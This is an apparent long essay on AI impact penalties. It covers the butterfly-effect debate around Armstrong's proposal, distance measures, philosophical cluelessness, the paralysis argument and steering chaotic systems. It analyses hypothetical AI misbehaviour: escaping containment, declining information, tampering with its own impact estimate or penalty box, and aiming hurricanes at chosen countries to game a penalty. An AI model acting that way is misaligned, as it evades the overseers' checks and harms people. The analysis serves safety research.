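Yudkowsky had objected that, under Armstrong's proposal, an AI would use enormous force to cancel out butterfly effects. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that there would be nothing to cancel. He argued that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that its beliefs about the outside world hardly change when it moves electrons in its circuits. A chaotic system with plenty of random inputs settles into the same distribution even if one of those inputs changes. His sneeze might be causally connected to a hurricane, but it would not make a hurricane more likely.

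He suggested imagining a hurricane that occurs if, and only if, an odd number of a million possible events happen. No system could be more sensitive, since changing any one event always creates or prevents the hurricane. But if even one of the events the AI doesn't affect is an independent fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is exactly 50% whatever the AI does.

The argument still holds if the AI knows something about every input. If there are n other inputs and the AI has confidence p in its guess about each, its own choice changes the probability of a hurricane by (2p − 1)ⁿ. With 50 other inputs and 90% confidence in each guess, the change is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 14 in a million. The probability is about seven in a million above 50% with one choice and the same amount below 50% with the other.

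| Other inputs | Confidence in each | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.000014 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.36 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.000000002 |

A commenter called wedrifid objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in someone's ignorance, and that in a universe where the sneeze prevents the hurricane, it simply prevents it. That is true, but it doesn't refute Christiano's claim, because he was defending a penalty that the AI calculates from its own beliefs, which reflect its ignorance.

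Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks whether a certain computer program halts, the AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes its containment and destroys Florida in a way that resembles the hurricane as closely as possible. Christiano argues that the AI couldn't realise this without nearly perfect information about nearly all the other inputs to the weather.

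Wedrifid then gave a version of the story that doesn't depend on the weather. In it, a proof that the program halts also proves a theorem, which leads to a discovery in applied physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee all this, and also that refusing to answer would show the researchers how important the answer was. Every option, including silence, now changes the world a great deal. A single predictable chain of effects is enough to bring the problem back, even if many unpredictable ones cancel out. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and said he would have made the same point. In Yudkowsky's own version, the answer causes a researcher to leave their partner, and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

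Christiano replied that the AI could be kept in the insulated box under the one-hour limit, so that people would read its output only after the period it cares about. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added, since an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, has a very short output and is then destroyed might be just as safe without it. Christiano said he had stayed in the argument only to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle. He was more doubtful than Armstrong that any notion of low impact would also let an AI do useful work.

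Christiano seems right about chaos. Wedrifid's chain isn't chaotic, because each link makes the next one more likely in a way the AI can work out. An impact measure is supposed to register effects like that. But the energy source may be exactly what the researchers hoped for. Even if the measure compares predictions, an AI penalized heavily for the energy source has a reason to withhold the answer or undo the result, just as an AI that cures cancer might kill other people to keep the death rate steady.

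### Which distance?

The table of hurricanes shows a weakness of the largest gap, the version in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. When the AI spares the eastern half of the coast and doubles the danger in the west, no single place's probability changes by more than 0.01, but total variation is 0.5. If an observer learns where the hurricane struck and has to guess whether the AI acted, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the best strategy is right with probability (1 + total variation)/2. That is 50% for the AI with no predictable effect, 75% for the one that shifts the danger west, and 99.5% for the one that picks a city.

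The standard way to compare distributions in information theory is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(w) log [P₀(w) / P₁(w)], added up over all worlds w

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the divergence is infinite here, because the formula divides by each world's probability with the AI on, which is zero for every exact world that is possible with the AI off. Grouping worlds into cells removes these zeros, but the divergence is still infinite if the AI sends the hurricane into one city for certain, because the other 99 places then have a probability of zero. Total variation can't exceed 1, but without the cells it equals 1 for every act.

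Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded relatives of the Kullback–Leibler divergence as possible substitutes but don't settle on one. They also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as how spread out they are and how many peaks they have, reasoning that a powerful AI with a goal would narrow the range of likely futures. But if a hurricane has a 90% chance of hitting empty marsh and a 10% chance of hitting a city, an AI could swap the two probabilities without changing the distribution's shape.

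Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals treats impact as low if it is hard to detect. If nobody today could tell from all the surviving evidence whether a certain 19th-century Londoner ever existed, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the test might use the state of the world 50 years later. An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might always be able to tell that the AI had been running, so they suppose that the reasoner receives a random sample instead. The reasoner compares two hypotheses, that the AI ran and that it didn't, and they measure what fraction of the evidence it needs before one hypothesis makes the evidence more than ten times as likely, on average, as the other. An AI that rebuilt the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough. Their formula sets R equal to this fraction, so R gets smaller as the impact grows, and a designer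 would have to invert it before subtracting it from the task score.

Detectability doesn't measure damage, since an AI that paints a small red dot on every lamp post is easy to detect but harmless. Total variation doesn't measure damage either, and the designer can reduce this problem only through the choice of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein's remaining option accounts for the size of the AI's effects. It uses a large collection of utility functions, which assign a value to each future. The penalty is the biggest change the AI's presence makes to the expected value of any of these functions. If one of them counts deaths, a plan that is likely to kill a thousand people has a much bigger penalty than a plan that is likely to kill ten.

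All these distances are also hard to measure in practice. An AI can rarely write down its probabilities exactly, so it has to estimate them by simulating many futures, and two random samples from the same distribution almost never match perfectly. If it simulates 100 hurricanes with its action and 100 without, the total variation between the samples will be around 0.5 even though the true distance is 0. With 10,000 of each, it falls to about 0.06. *SafeLife 1.0* reports the same effect in its grid worlds, where randomly changing patterns always show some side effect even if the agent never touches them.

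### Victims nobody can name

*Low impact*, a reference page on low-impact agents, objects that counting only foreseeable effects confuses the AI's model of the world with the world itself. The author asks whether an AI could then release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt, though the victims would die whether or not the AI could have identified them.

Whether the penalty registers the poison depends on which predictions the AI compares. Take a town of 100,000 people, each with a 1% chance of dying in the coming year, and let the poison raise everyone's risk equally. (The figures are invented.)

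| Extra deaths expected | Largest change in one person's risk | Total variation in the number of deaths | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 0.13 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1 | 10,000 |

If the penalty is the largest difference in predictions for any one person, it barely rises even when a poison kills a thousand people. Total variation in the yearly number of deaths does detect the poison, but it has effectively reached its maximum by that point, so using ten times as much poison would not raise it. Comparing expected deaths gives the right answer in every row, and the AI doesn't need to identify any of the victims. The objection therefore works against some versions of the penalty, but not against one that includes totals and grows with them.

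Comparing predictions still fails to penalise the deaths if the AI doesn't suspect that the substance is poisonous. If it sees even a 1% chance that the substance will kill a thousand people, expected deaths rise by ten. If it sees no chance at all, the penalty is zero and the people die anyway. An AI that estimated the realised difference would miss the deaths too, so this weakness isn't specific to comparing predictions. Courts deal with a similar problem by asking what a defendant should have foreseen.

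Researchers in medical statistics disagree about the same distinction. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would recover without treatment. Drug A cures 30 of the others and harms nobody. Drug B cures 40 of the others but kills 10 people who would have recovered. Either way 80 patients recover, so the drugs have the same recovery rate. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm by how much better off a person would have been under some default action. It proves that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. That is 30 − 0 for drug A and 40 − 10 for drug B, so the total is the same, and drug B's harm shows up only when benefit and harm are calculated separately.

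But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title, explains that group data therefore only put bounds on how many people a drug harmed. In this example, the recovery rates allow any number from 0 to 20. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the lower bound is enough for detecting harm. It proves that this bound is above zero exactly when simply comparing the two distributions would also reveal harm, and concludes that reasoning about what would have happened to each individual is unnecessary.

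Another advantage of the lower bound for impact measures is that chaos doesn't inflate it. Total variation is the smallest expected realised difference compatible with the AI's two distributions, whatever the hidden connection between the two worlds. If waste heat moves a hurricane at random, nearly everyone it kills would otherwise have lived, and other people would have died instead. A measure of individual harm counts all of those deaths against the AI, whichever way it cools the building. A designer who compares predictions avoids this, but has to accept that drug B may look as good as drug A. She can reduce the problem by having the AI predict outcomes for each patient separately. If a blood test identifies the ten people drug B would kill, their predicted risk rises from 0 to 1.

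### What happens as the AI learns more?

The difference in predictions is small for chaotic effects only because the AI is uncertain. If it could predict everything, each distribution would put all its probability on one outcome, and the total variation distance between them would be 1 whenever the hurricane struck a different place. Comparing predictions would then be the same as comparing outcomes, and the original objection would apply in full. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that the AI's limitations make their approach easier.

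In practice the limit may be very far away. In the parity model with a million other inputs, the AI's choice changes the chance of a hurricane by a tenth only if the AI's error rate on each input is about one in a million. The model is only a rough guide, because the real atmosphere doesn't depend equally on every input. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the general point that no intelligence could predict a long chain of small effects once it passes through something chaotic. Weather a few days ahead is easier to predict, and an AI with excellent instruments might well foresee how its waste heat would alter tomorrow's clouds.

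Part of this growth in the penalty is desirable. If an AI knows that its waste heat will push a storm onto a town, its designers would want it to take the storm into account. But a better forecaster would also find predictable effects in acts that its designers consider harmless, and the added penalties might eventually stop it from doing any work.

Armstrong accepted that outcome in 2012 as a safe failure. He wanted to fill the list of variables with quantities that small acts affect unpredictably and large acts affect predictably. If the AI learned to predict how small acts affect even one of them, the penalty would rise and the AI would do nothing. In his example, the variable is a share index. The AI might correctly predict that the index will rise because the company that built it is about to sell shares on the strength of a successful first test. It would then refuse to produce that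 success. Armstrong suggested that the index's volatility might be harder for the AI to predict than its level. But a designer who chooses variables because the AI can't predict them has to keep ahead of the AI's abilities.

A penalty that rises with knowledge also gives the AI a reason not to learn. Suppose the data-centre AI earns 8 points for normal cooling, and a complete change in its predictions carries a penalty of 10. At first it has no idea where the hurricane will strike in either case, so the penalty is 0 and it expects to score 8. Suppose it is then offered a free and perfect forecast of where the hurricane will strike if it cools the building and where the hurricane will strike if it doesn't. There is a 99% chance that the two places differ, in which case cooling would score −2, so the AI would stay idle and score 0. In the remaining 1% of cases it would cool the building and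 score 8. It therefore expects to score only 0.08 with the forecast and will turn it down, even though the forecast might have warned a city. For an ordinary decision-maker, free information can never lower the expected score.

Naiff and Goel describe a more direct form of the problem, in which the AI alters its own model of the world until it believes its plans have little impact. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal. An AI that fakes its reward gains only the reward, whereas one that fakes its impact estimate is free to pursue its goals in the real world. They found almost no research on this problem in connection with low impact.

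Armstrong and Levinstein consider what happens if the AI modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They give an argument that this shouldn't matter, since an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they add that the argument "does not feel fully reassuring". A sloppy definition could undermine it. For example, if the penalty depends on "the output of that box over there", the AI can lower the penalty by changing the box.

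The detectability proposal removes some of the advantage an AI gets from ignorance. The AI has to estimate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same background information, so it gains nothing by failing to think a problem through. It can still gain by avoiding collecting information, because the ideal reasoner has only what the AI has collected. A designer could have a separate system collect the data and calculate the penalty, but that system would have to forecast at least as well as the AI.

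### Breakfast before an election

Armstrong and Levinstein test intuitions with an example in which an AI's choice of breakfast decides an election, and they think this choice should count as low impact. The voter in their example is unpredictable. If the AI gives Alice a 50% chance of winning whether it serves apricots or biscuits, the difference in predictions is 0, so the penalty matches their view even though the choice may change who becomes president.

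Filan's collection of test cases includes a version in which the AI can foresee the result. The AI is serving breakfast to Charlie, who has the deciding vote between Alice and Bob. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, but if he gets them he will vote for Bob. Biscuits are a common breakfast, and nobody would be surprised to see a cook serve them. Filan takes Armstrong and Levinstein to favour serving the biscuits, but he isn't so sure. He writes that an AI free to decide many close calls could put an undesirable amount of pressure on important features of the world. He also notes that the usual impact penalties would lead the AI to serve apricots.

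Armstrong suggested a stranger variation to Filan. The AI can cook either a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast", which is more delicious and nutritious than any other breakfast and which only this AI can make. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after a mega-breakfast. Filan is somewhat unsure about this case too, but his instinct is that the AI should cook the normal breakfast. He thinks that if this is right, the AI should also have served the apricots.

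Anyone might have given Charlie biscuits, but only the AI could have given him a mega-breakfast. A penalty on the predicted election result ignores this difference. If the AI knows how Charlie will vote, the default candidate's chance of winning falls from 1 to 0 in both cases, so both get the maximum penalty. If the AI has no idea how breakfast affects his vote, neither gets any penalty.

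## Do unforeseeable effects really cancel out?

Comparing predictions answers the butterfly effect objection only if an act's unforeseeable effects seem as likely to go one way as the other. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of symmetry for over a century, because they want to know whether people can judge an act by its consequences while foreseeing so few of them.

James Lenman gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Shiller (2020) quotes his main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares out of compassion. Suppose Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hitler's millions of victims are then also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

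The link is fairly plausible. A hundred generations back, Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places, far more than the number of people alive at the time. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who had descendants in the 20th century were ancestors of Hitler.

Lenman argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) lays out his argument. Acts that change who is born have vast effects that nobody can trace, and the effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore hardly ever know whether they acted rightly. They couldn't even know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that also changed who was born afterwards. But everyone knows he acted wrongly, so consequentialism must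 be false.

### Large totals, unchanged averages

One response is that effects fade, like ripples on a pond. G. E. Moore suggested this cautiously in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart more confidently in 1973. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) rejects it because even a delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and the difference then lasts for that child's whole life.

Another response is that the hidden effects are large but cancel out. Greaves answers with the mathematics of random walks. Suppose an act has a visible benefit of 10 and n hidden effects, each independently adding or subtracting 1 with equal probability. Some cancelling is nearly certain, but the average size of their sum, ignoring its sign, grows in proportion to √n.

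| Hidden effects | Average size of their sum | Chance that the act does more good than harm | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 | about 84% | 10 |
| 10,000 | about 80 | about 54% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 800 | about 50.4% | 10 |

With a million hidden effects, the visible benefit is almost no help in predicting whether the act will turn out well. Greaves accepts this. But the expected total is 10 in every row, so a person who chooses by expected value should still perform the act.

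The last column assumes that each hidden effect is as likely to be good as bad. Greaves defends this assumption by pointing out that for every story about an action's distant effects, we can imagine a matching story about the alternative. Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could walking past her. If we should be equally confident in both stories, the possibility of the dictator gives us no reason to prefer either action.

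### Does this need a principle of indifference?

Under the principle of indifference, a person with no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give them equal probability. Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. In Greaves's example, somebody is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours, and it doesn't determine which list to use.

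Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Doctors interpreting a medical trial often start from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, and few patients refuse treatment because of that. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks it clearly applies to the old lady, since each story has an exact counterpart. A forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, goes further and argues that the reply needs no such principle. According to the post, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and nobody has offered a competing reason.

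That is a fair answer to a person deciding whether to save a child, but an impact measure also needs the AI's probabilities to actually match. An AI with badly chosen starting beliefs might be 90% sure, for no reason, that moving its arm to the left leads to a hurricane. For the weather, mixing largely removes this worry, because forecasters who disagree about today's air still arrive at nearly the same chance of a hurricane next year, without having to apply the principle of indifference to the hurricane itself.

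Shiller argues that history behaves similarly, provided nature contains genuine chance. In his illustration, one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone repeatedly tosses one of them, switching to the other coin whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The choice of starting coin still changes the chance of heads by about 66 percentage points after ten tosses, but by under 2 points after a hundred. Similarly, Richard's mercy made Hitler himself possible, but it may have barely changed the chance of a genocidal dictator in the 20th century.

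This is compatible with Greaves's random walk. She describes how far apart two actual histories end up, while Shiller compares the probabilities of broad kinds of history, using the same quantity as total variation. An act can make the two histories end up very far apart while barely changing those probabilities.

The weak point is the assumption that later events keep reversing the effects of earlier ones. If the coins went against their bias only once in 10,000 tosses, the starting coin would still change the probabilities for the hundredth toss by 98 percentage points. Shiller exempts acts with a clear long-run tendency, but people can't always tell in advance which acts those are. A designer has good reason to rely on symmetry for the weather, but much less evidence for it with constitutions or moral norms.

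### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, a person has some reasons to expect the hidden effects of an act to be systematically good, other reasons to expect them to be systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But the children who survive grow up and have children, and lower child mortality also affects how many children families choose to have. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign funding might also weaken the pressure on a government to provide health care itself. These arguments have no symmetrical counterparts. The reasons for thinking the world is overpopulated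 differ from the reasons for thinking it is underpopulated, so indifference doesn't justify giving them equal weight.

One way to represent this is with *imprecise credences*, a whole set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefit of the nets is 10, and the indirect effects are worth either +30 or −30. (The figures are invented.) If p is the probability that the indirect effects are good, the expected total is

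10 + 30(2p − 1)

If the evidence supports any p from 0.3 to 0.7, the total ranges from −2 to 22. Some probabilities in the set favour buying the nets and others favour keeping the money. Greaves considers several rules for such cases, including a liberal rule that permits both options and a restrictive rule that permits neither. On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate which option is permissible, which would explain why the choice feels uncomfortable. She also notes that choosing a degree course or deciding to have children has the same structure, and that most people cope with those decisions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, rejects her distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

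Tyler Cowen and Joanna Burch-Brown replied earlier to Lenman that people can still judge some acts. According to Shiller's summary, Cowen argued in 2006 that people can make reasonable guesses about certain significant acts, and Burch-Brown argued in 2014 that people can know the typical consequences of a type of act without knowing those of any single act. In the random-walk model, an act with a visible benefit of 1,000 and a million hidden effects would still be beneficial overall about 84% of the time, which supports Cowen. But saving many lives also creates far more hidden effects than saving one, so the advantage may not last. Greaves disagrees with Cowen that cancellation solves the problem.

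Burch-Brown's argument is statistical. Suppose a million people each do an act with a visible benefit of 10 and hidden effects that typically add or subtract 1,000. If the hidden effects are independent, the visible benefits total 10 million, while the hidden effects typically total only about 1 million in either direction, so the practice as a whole is almost certain to do good. But this works only if the hidden effects have no shared tendency, and a shared tendency is what people fear in the bednet case.

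Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts imprecise probabilities and looks for ways to act despite them. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues) formalises the common intuition that people should set aside consequences they are clueless about. It offers two versions, which *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains briefly. The bottom-up version leaves out every person for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is determinate. Bottom-up bracketing would presumably favour the nets, since they clearly help the children who sleep under them.

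An impact measure could ignore contested effects in the same way, but it would then ignore a large change in population because experts disagree about it. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defends a more radical argument from "unawareness", which means that people have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter. Widening a range of probabilities doesn't help with an outcome that nobody has thought of, and an AI can also fail to think of some outcomes.

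### Harming people who would not have existed

A designer might try to avoid these sums by penalising only harm to individuals. Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* makes this difficult. *Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) describes a couple who can conceive now and have a child with a serious health condition, whose life will still be worth living, or wait and have a child without it. It seems they ought to wait. But waiting would produce a different child, so if they conceive now, they don't make things worse for the child they have, and it is hard to say whom they have wronged.

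Parfit extended the problem to whole societies. If a country uses up its natural resources, its later inhabitants are poorer, but most of them would never have existed under another policy, because different people would have met and had children. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes Parfit's remark that he "would be tempted to suppress the argument", because he didn't want people to become less concerned about the distant future.

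For an AI, the problem arises even if most of its acts are trivial. Suppose it buries poisonous waste that leaks in 200 years. By then its other acts, however trivial, will have changed who is alive, so the victims would not have existed if the AI had stayed idle. A penalty that counts only people who are worse off than under inaction would be zero, but a penalty on expected deaths from poisoning would still apply.

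### The paralysis argument

Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that saving one life doesn't make up for taking another. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that anyone who holds these views should do almost nothing.

MacAskill and Mogensen begin with enchanted dice in a sealed box. Someone who shakes the box gains a dollar, but the roll is also about equally likely to save a life or to kill someone. On the usual view that harms count for more than equal benefits, the person shouldn't shake it. They think driving to the supermarket is much the same. The drive delays other people slightly, which changes who is born, and some of the new people will cause fatal accidents while others will prevent them.

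Suppose the drive eventually causes N deaths and prevents N others, and a death caused counts k times as much as a death prevented. The hidden effects are then worth

N − kN = −(k − 1)N

With N = 1,000 and k = 1.1, the drive is as bad as failing to prevent 100 deaths, which shopping can't justify. Someone who stays at home only allows whatever deaths follow, so the extra weight doesn't apply. The argument doesn't require chaos. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a red herring because systems that aren't chaotic can also be sensitive to small changes, and chaotic ones often keep their large-scale order.

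They present the conclusion as absurd and use it to question the premises. One objection is that people aren't responsible for effects they can't foresee. They reply that foreseeability can't be defined by a single probability threshold. Even if the chance that pressing a button will kill one person is just small enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people is not.

Another objection is that the drive leaves nobody worse off in expectation, since everyone is as likely to gain from it as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more passengers. Buying it may improve everyone's chances in advance, but they think it would still be wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the ambulance's victim is easy to foresee once a pedestrian steps into the road, whereas nobody ever learns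 who died because of the drive. A commenter in the forum discussion *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'* suggests that opponents of doing harm would instead limit the foreseeable harm to each person, perhaps with a soft limit that acts as a penalty. That would permit the drive, but if the limit applied only to each person's risk, it would also permit poisoning a large town, provided the risk to each resident was small enough.

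It is also unclear whether sitting still counts as doing nothing. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves. Staying put seems to count as killing. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain that their argument recommends stillness, but they think any alternative would be nearly as unappealing. Sealing oneself in a bunker would limit further effects, but buying and stocking it would already have changed who is born. Joe Slater argues that consequentialists can still judge acts in "closed scenarios", where effects can't spread. The insulated box that commenters proposed for Armstrong's AI is meant to create such a scenario.

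### What carries over to penalties?

A typical impact penalty is harsher than the morality in the paralysis argument. It counts the size of each change and ignores its sign, so a life saved adds as much to the penalty as a life lost. The following table scores two acts by their effect on deaths: an ordinary act that unforeseeably causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others, and a rescue that predictably prevents 100 deaths and has no other effect.

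| Rule | Ordinary act | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Add up benefits and harms | 0 | +100 |
| Count harms double | −100 | +100 |
| Penalise every actual change in who dies | −200 | −100 |
| Penalise the change in expected deaths | 0 | −100 |

The third rule is more likely to cause paralysis than counting harms double is. Under it, no good change can offset a bad one, so the rescue is worth doing only if it raises the task score.

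Penalising the change in the actual total instead would let the 100 deaths on each side cancel, but as in the random walk, the hidden effects would still usually leave a large net change. Let V₁ be some total if the AI acts and V₀ the same total if it doesn't. The expected realised difference is E|V₁ − V₀|, and the difference in predictions is |E[V₁] − E[V₀]|. With a million hidden effects, the expected realised difference is about 798 for an act with a visible effect of 10 and about 896 for an act with a visible harm of 500. If the hidden effects are symmetric, the differences in predictions are 10 and 500. The second act's visible effect is thus fifty times as large, but its expected realised difference is only about 12% larger.

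Realised differences may not even be well defined. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts the foundations of judging acts by their actual consequences. If there is no fact about exactly which world would have followed from inaction, V₀ has no definite value. Two of the repairs he examines replace actual consequences with probabilities.

Complex cluelessness is a problem for predicted differences. In the bednet example, the penalty for the change in expected value ranges from 0 to 22, depending on which p the AI uses. Choosing the highest penalty in the range makes the AI avoid most important work, while choosing the lowest lets it ignore serious risks. An AI with a single precise probability avoids this choice, but its penalty then depends on an arbitrary number in its beliefs.

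The analogy with ethics fails in several places. Lenman's difficulty is that nobody knows whether the hidden effects are good or bad, but an impact measure doesn't require this knowledge. If the nets will certainly enlarge a population by a million, a measure that includes population can count that increase even if philosophers disagree about its value.

Inaction also has a different status. MacAskill and Mogensen need a contested distinction between doing harm and allowing it, since someone who stays at home also influences the future, but under an inaction baseline the designer sets the penalty for doing nothing at zero. And if a morality forbids leaving the house, that is a reason to reject it, whereas a useless machine is usually only a disappointment.

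MacAskill and Mogensen favour escaping the problem by devoting one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such acts have a predictable benefit large enough to outweigh the harms they cause by accident. An AI with an impact penalty can't use this escape, because a better future counts as impact under the penalty. Its designers wouldn't want it to either, since they added the penalty to stop it from reshaping the world according to its own plans.

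## Could an AI use chaos to steer events on purpose?

Chaotic effects cancel out only for an agent that can't predict them. Suppose a designer exempts every effect amplified by chaos, so that an AI isn't penalized for storms that its waste heat happens to move. If the AI can predict some of those effects, it can choose, among several equally good ways of doing its job, the one that sends a storm where it wants. It would incur no penalty, even though the result could be enormous. Choosing small acts for the sake of their amplified consequences is called *steering through chaos*.

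### Hurricanes aimed at chosen countries

Filan's collection of test cases includes "Chaotic Hurricanes", a companion to "Chaotic Weather". The AI again has to cool a data centre, and almost anything it does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, leaving the total roughly the same. Filan wants it to cool the building normally, in which case the hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. But it could instead engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes so that they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases that warm the planet and make the building harder to cool.

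Suppose again that there is one hurricane a year, equally likely to strike any of 100 places unless the AI aims it. Normal cooling is still worth 8 points, and cooling helped by an aimed hurricane is worth 10.

| What the measure records | Penalty for normal cooling | Penalty for aiming the hurricane | Weights μ at which the AI cools normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hurricanes | 0 | 0 | none |
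| Chance of a strike at each place (largest change) | 0 | 0.99 | above about 2 |

A measure that counts storms does not detect the AI's steering, because there is one storm whether or not the AI intervenes. A measure that records location does detect it, because the chance of a storm at the chosen place rises from 0.01 to 1. Totals suited the designer because accidental disturbances don't change them, but an AI can also deliberately keep the totals the same while rearranging the events they count.

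The AI can benefit even if its aim is imperfect. If it can only raise the chance that the event happens in its chosen place from 1% to 3%, its expected gain falls from 2 points to about 0.04. The penalty on location falls in the same proportion, to 0.02, so the same weights still deter it.

### How to control a chaotic system

The toy system that multiplies a number by ten at each step and drops the whole-number part shows what steering requires. Suppose an agent wants the first decimal to be 7. It can make this happen once, a hundred steps from now, by changing the 101st decimal to 7 today. The change is tiny, but the agent has to know the number to 101 decimals. Alternatively, it can read only three decimals and change the third one to 7 at every step. Each 7 becomes the first decimal two steps later, so after two steps the first decimal is always 7 while the agent continues, and no change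 is larger than 0.007. If the agent stops, its control lasts for two more steps.

Steering therefore takes measurements, a model of which way to push, and either extraordinary precision or repeated correction. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that the model can be built from data alone. A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating cycles, but they are unstable, so it never settles on one. The controller finds these cycles in past measurements, chooses the most useful one and waits until the system comes near it. It then slightly adjusts one setting on each pass, so that the next pass falls where the system's own motion carries it towards the cycle.

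The wait grows longer as the permitted adjustments get smaller. By Ott and colleagues' formula, allowing only a tenth of the adjustment in their main example makes the average wait about fifteen times as long. Noise sometimes knocks the system off its cycle and restarts the wait, and the method fails if this happens often. Even so, they thought chaos could be a great advantage to a controller. A small adjustment to a system in a stable cycle changes the cycle only slightly, whereas a chaotic system offers many cycles to choose from.

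Later work on "targeting" reduced the wait. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes how one small, well-chosen push can send a system to a desired state, even with a little noise or an imperfect model. In an example from *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), targeting brought the system to a region in about 10 time units, when it would otherwise typically take ten billion. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) then demonstrated targeting in a physical experiment.

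NASA had already used the idea in space. Its ISEE-3 probe, launched in 1978, orbited near a point between the Earth and the Sun where a small push can lead to a very different path. Starting in 1982, controllers used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to send it to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, which it reached in 1985. According to daviddarling.info, NASA worked by trial and error on that mission and used a more systematic method for Genesis, a later probe that lacked the fuel to bring its samples straight home. Spacecraft are unusually easy to steer this way because a few large bodies determine their motion and controllers can measure their positions very accurately.

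### From Lorenz's equations to storms

The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people might control the weather in a similar way, using small disturbances to change how it develops (as summarised in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, 2026). Simulation studies followed, but Sawada, Minamide and colleagues object in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) that earlier studies gave the controller unlimited foresight by treating one simulation without intervention as the truth, even beyond the time for which anyone could have forecast it. Those studies also typically altered the whole storm.

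Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested a controller without unlimited foresight. One run of Lorenz's 1963 equations stood in for nature, and the controller received only noisy measurements of it. The controller's task was to keep the fluid turning in one direction. Every eight time steps, it made three forecasts, each about 300 steps long. If any forecast showed the fluid changing direction, the controller nudged the "nature" run on each of the next seven steps, using the difference between a forecast in which the fluid changed direction and one in which it did not. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps for each setting.

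| Size of each nudge | Trials in which the fluid never changed direction |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 of 40 |
| 0.03 | 39 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 39 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 33 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 21 of 40 |

Nudges far smaller than the controller's typical measurement error of about 1.4 were enough, and bigger nudges were often worse. Random nudges were ineffective, and forecasts shorter than about 190 steps rarely worked.

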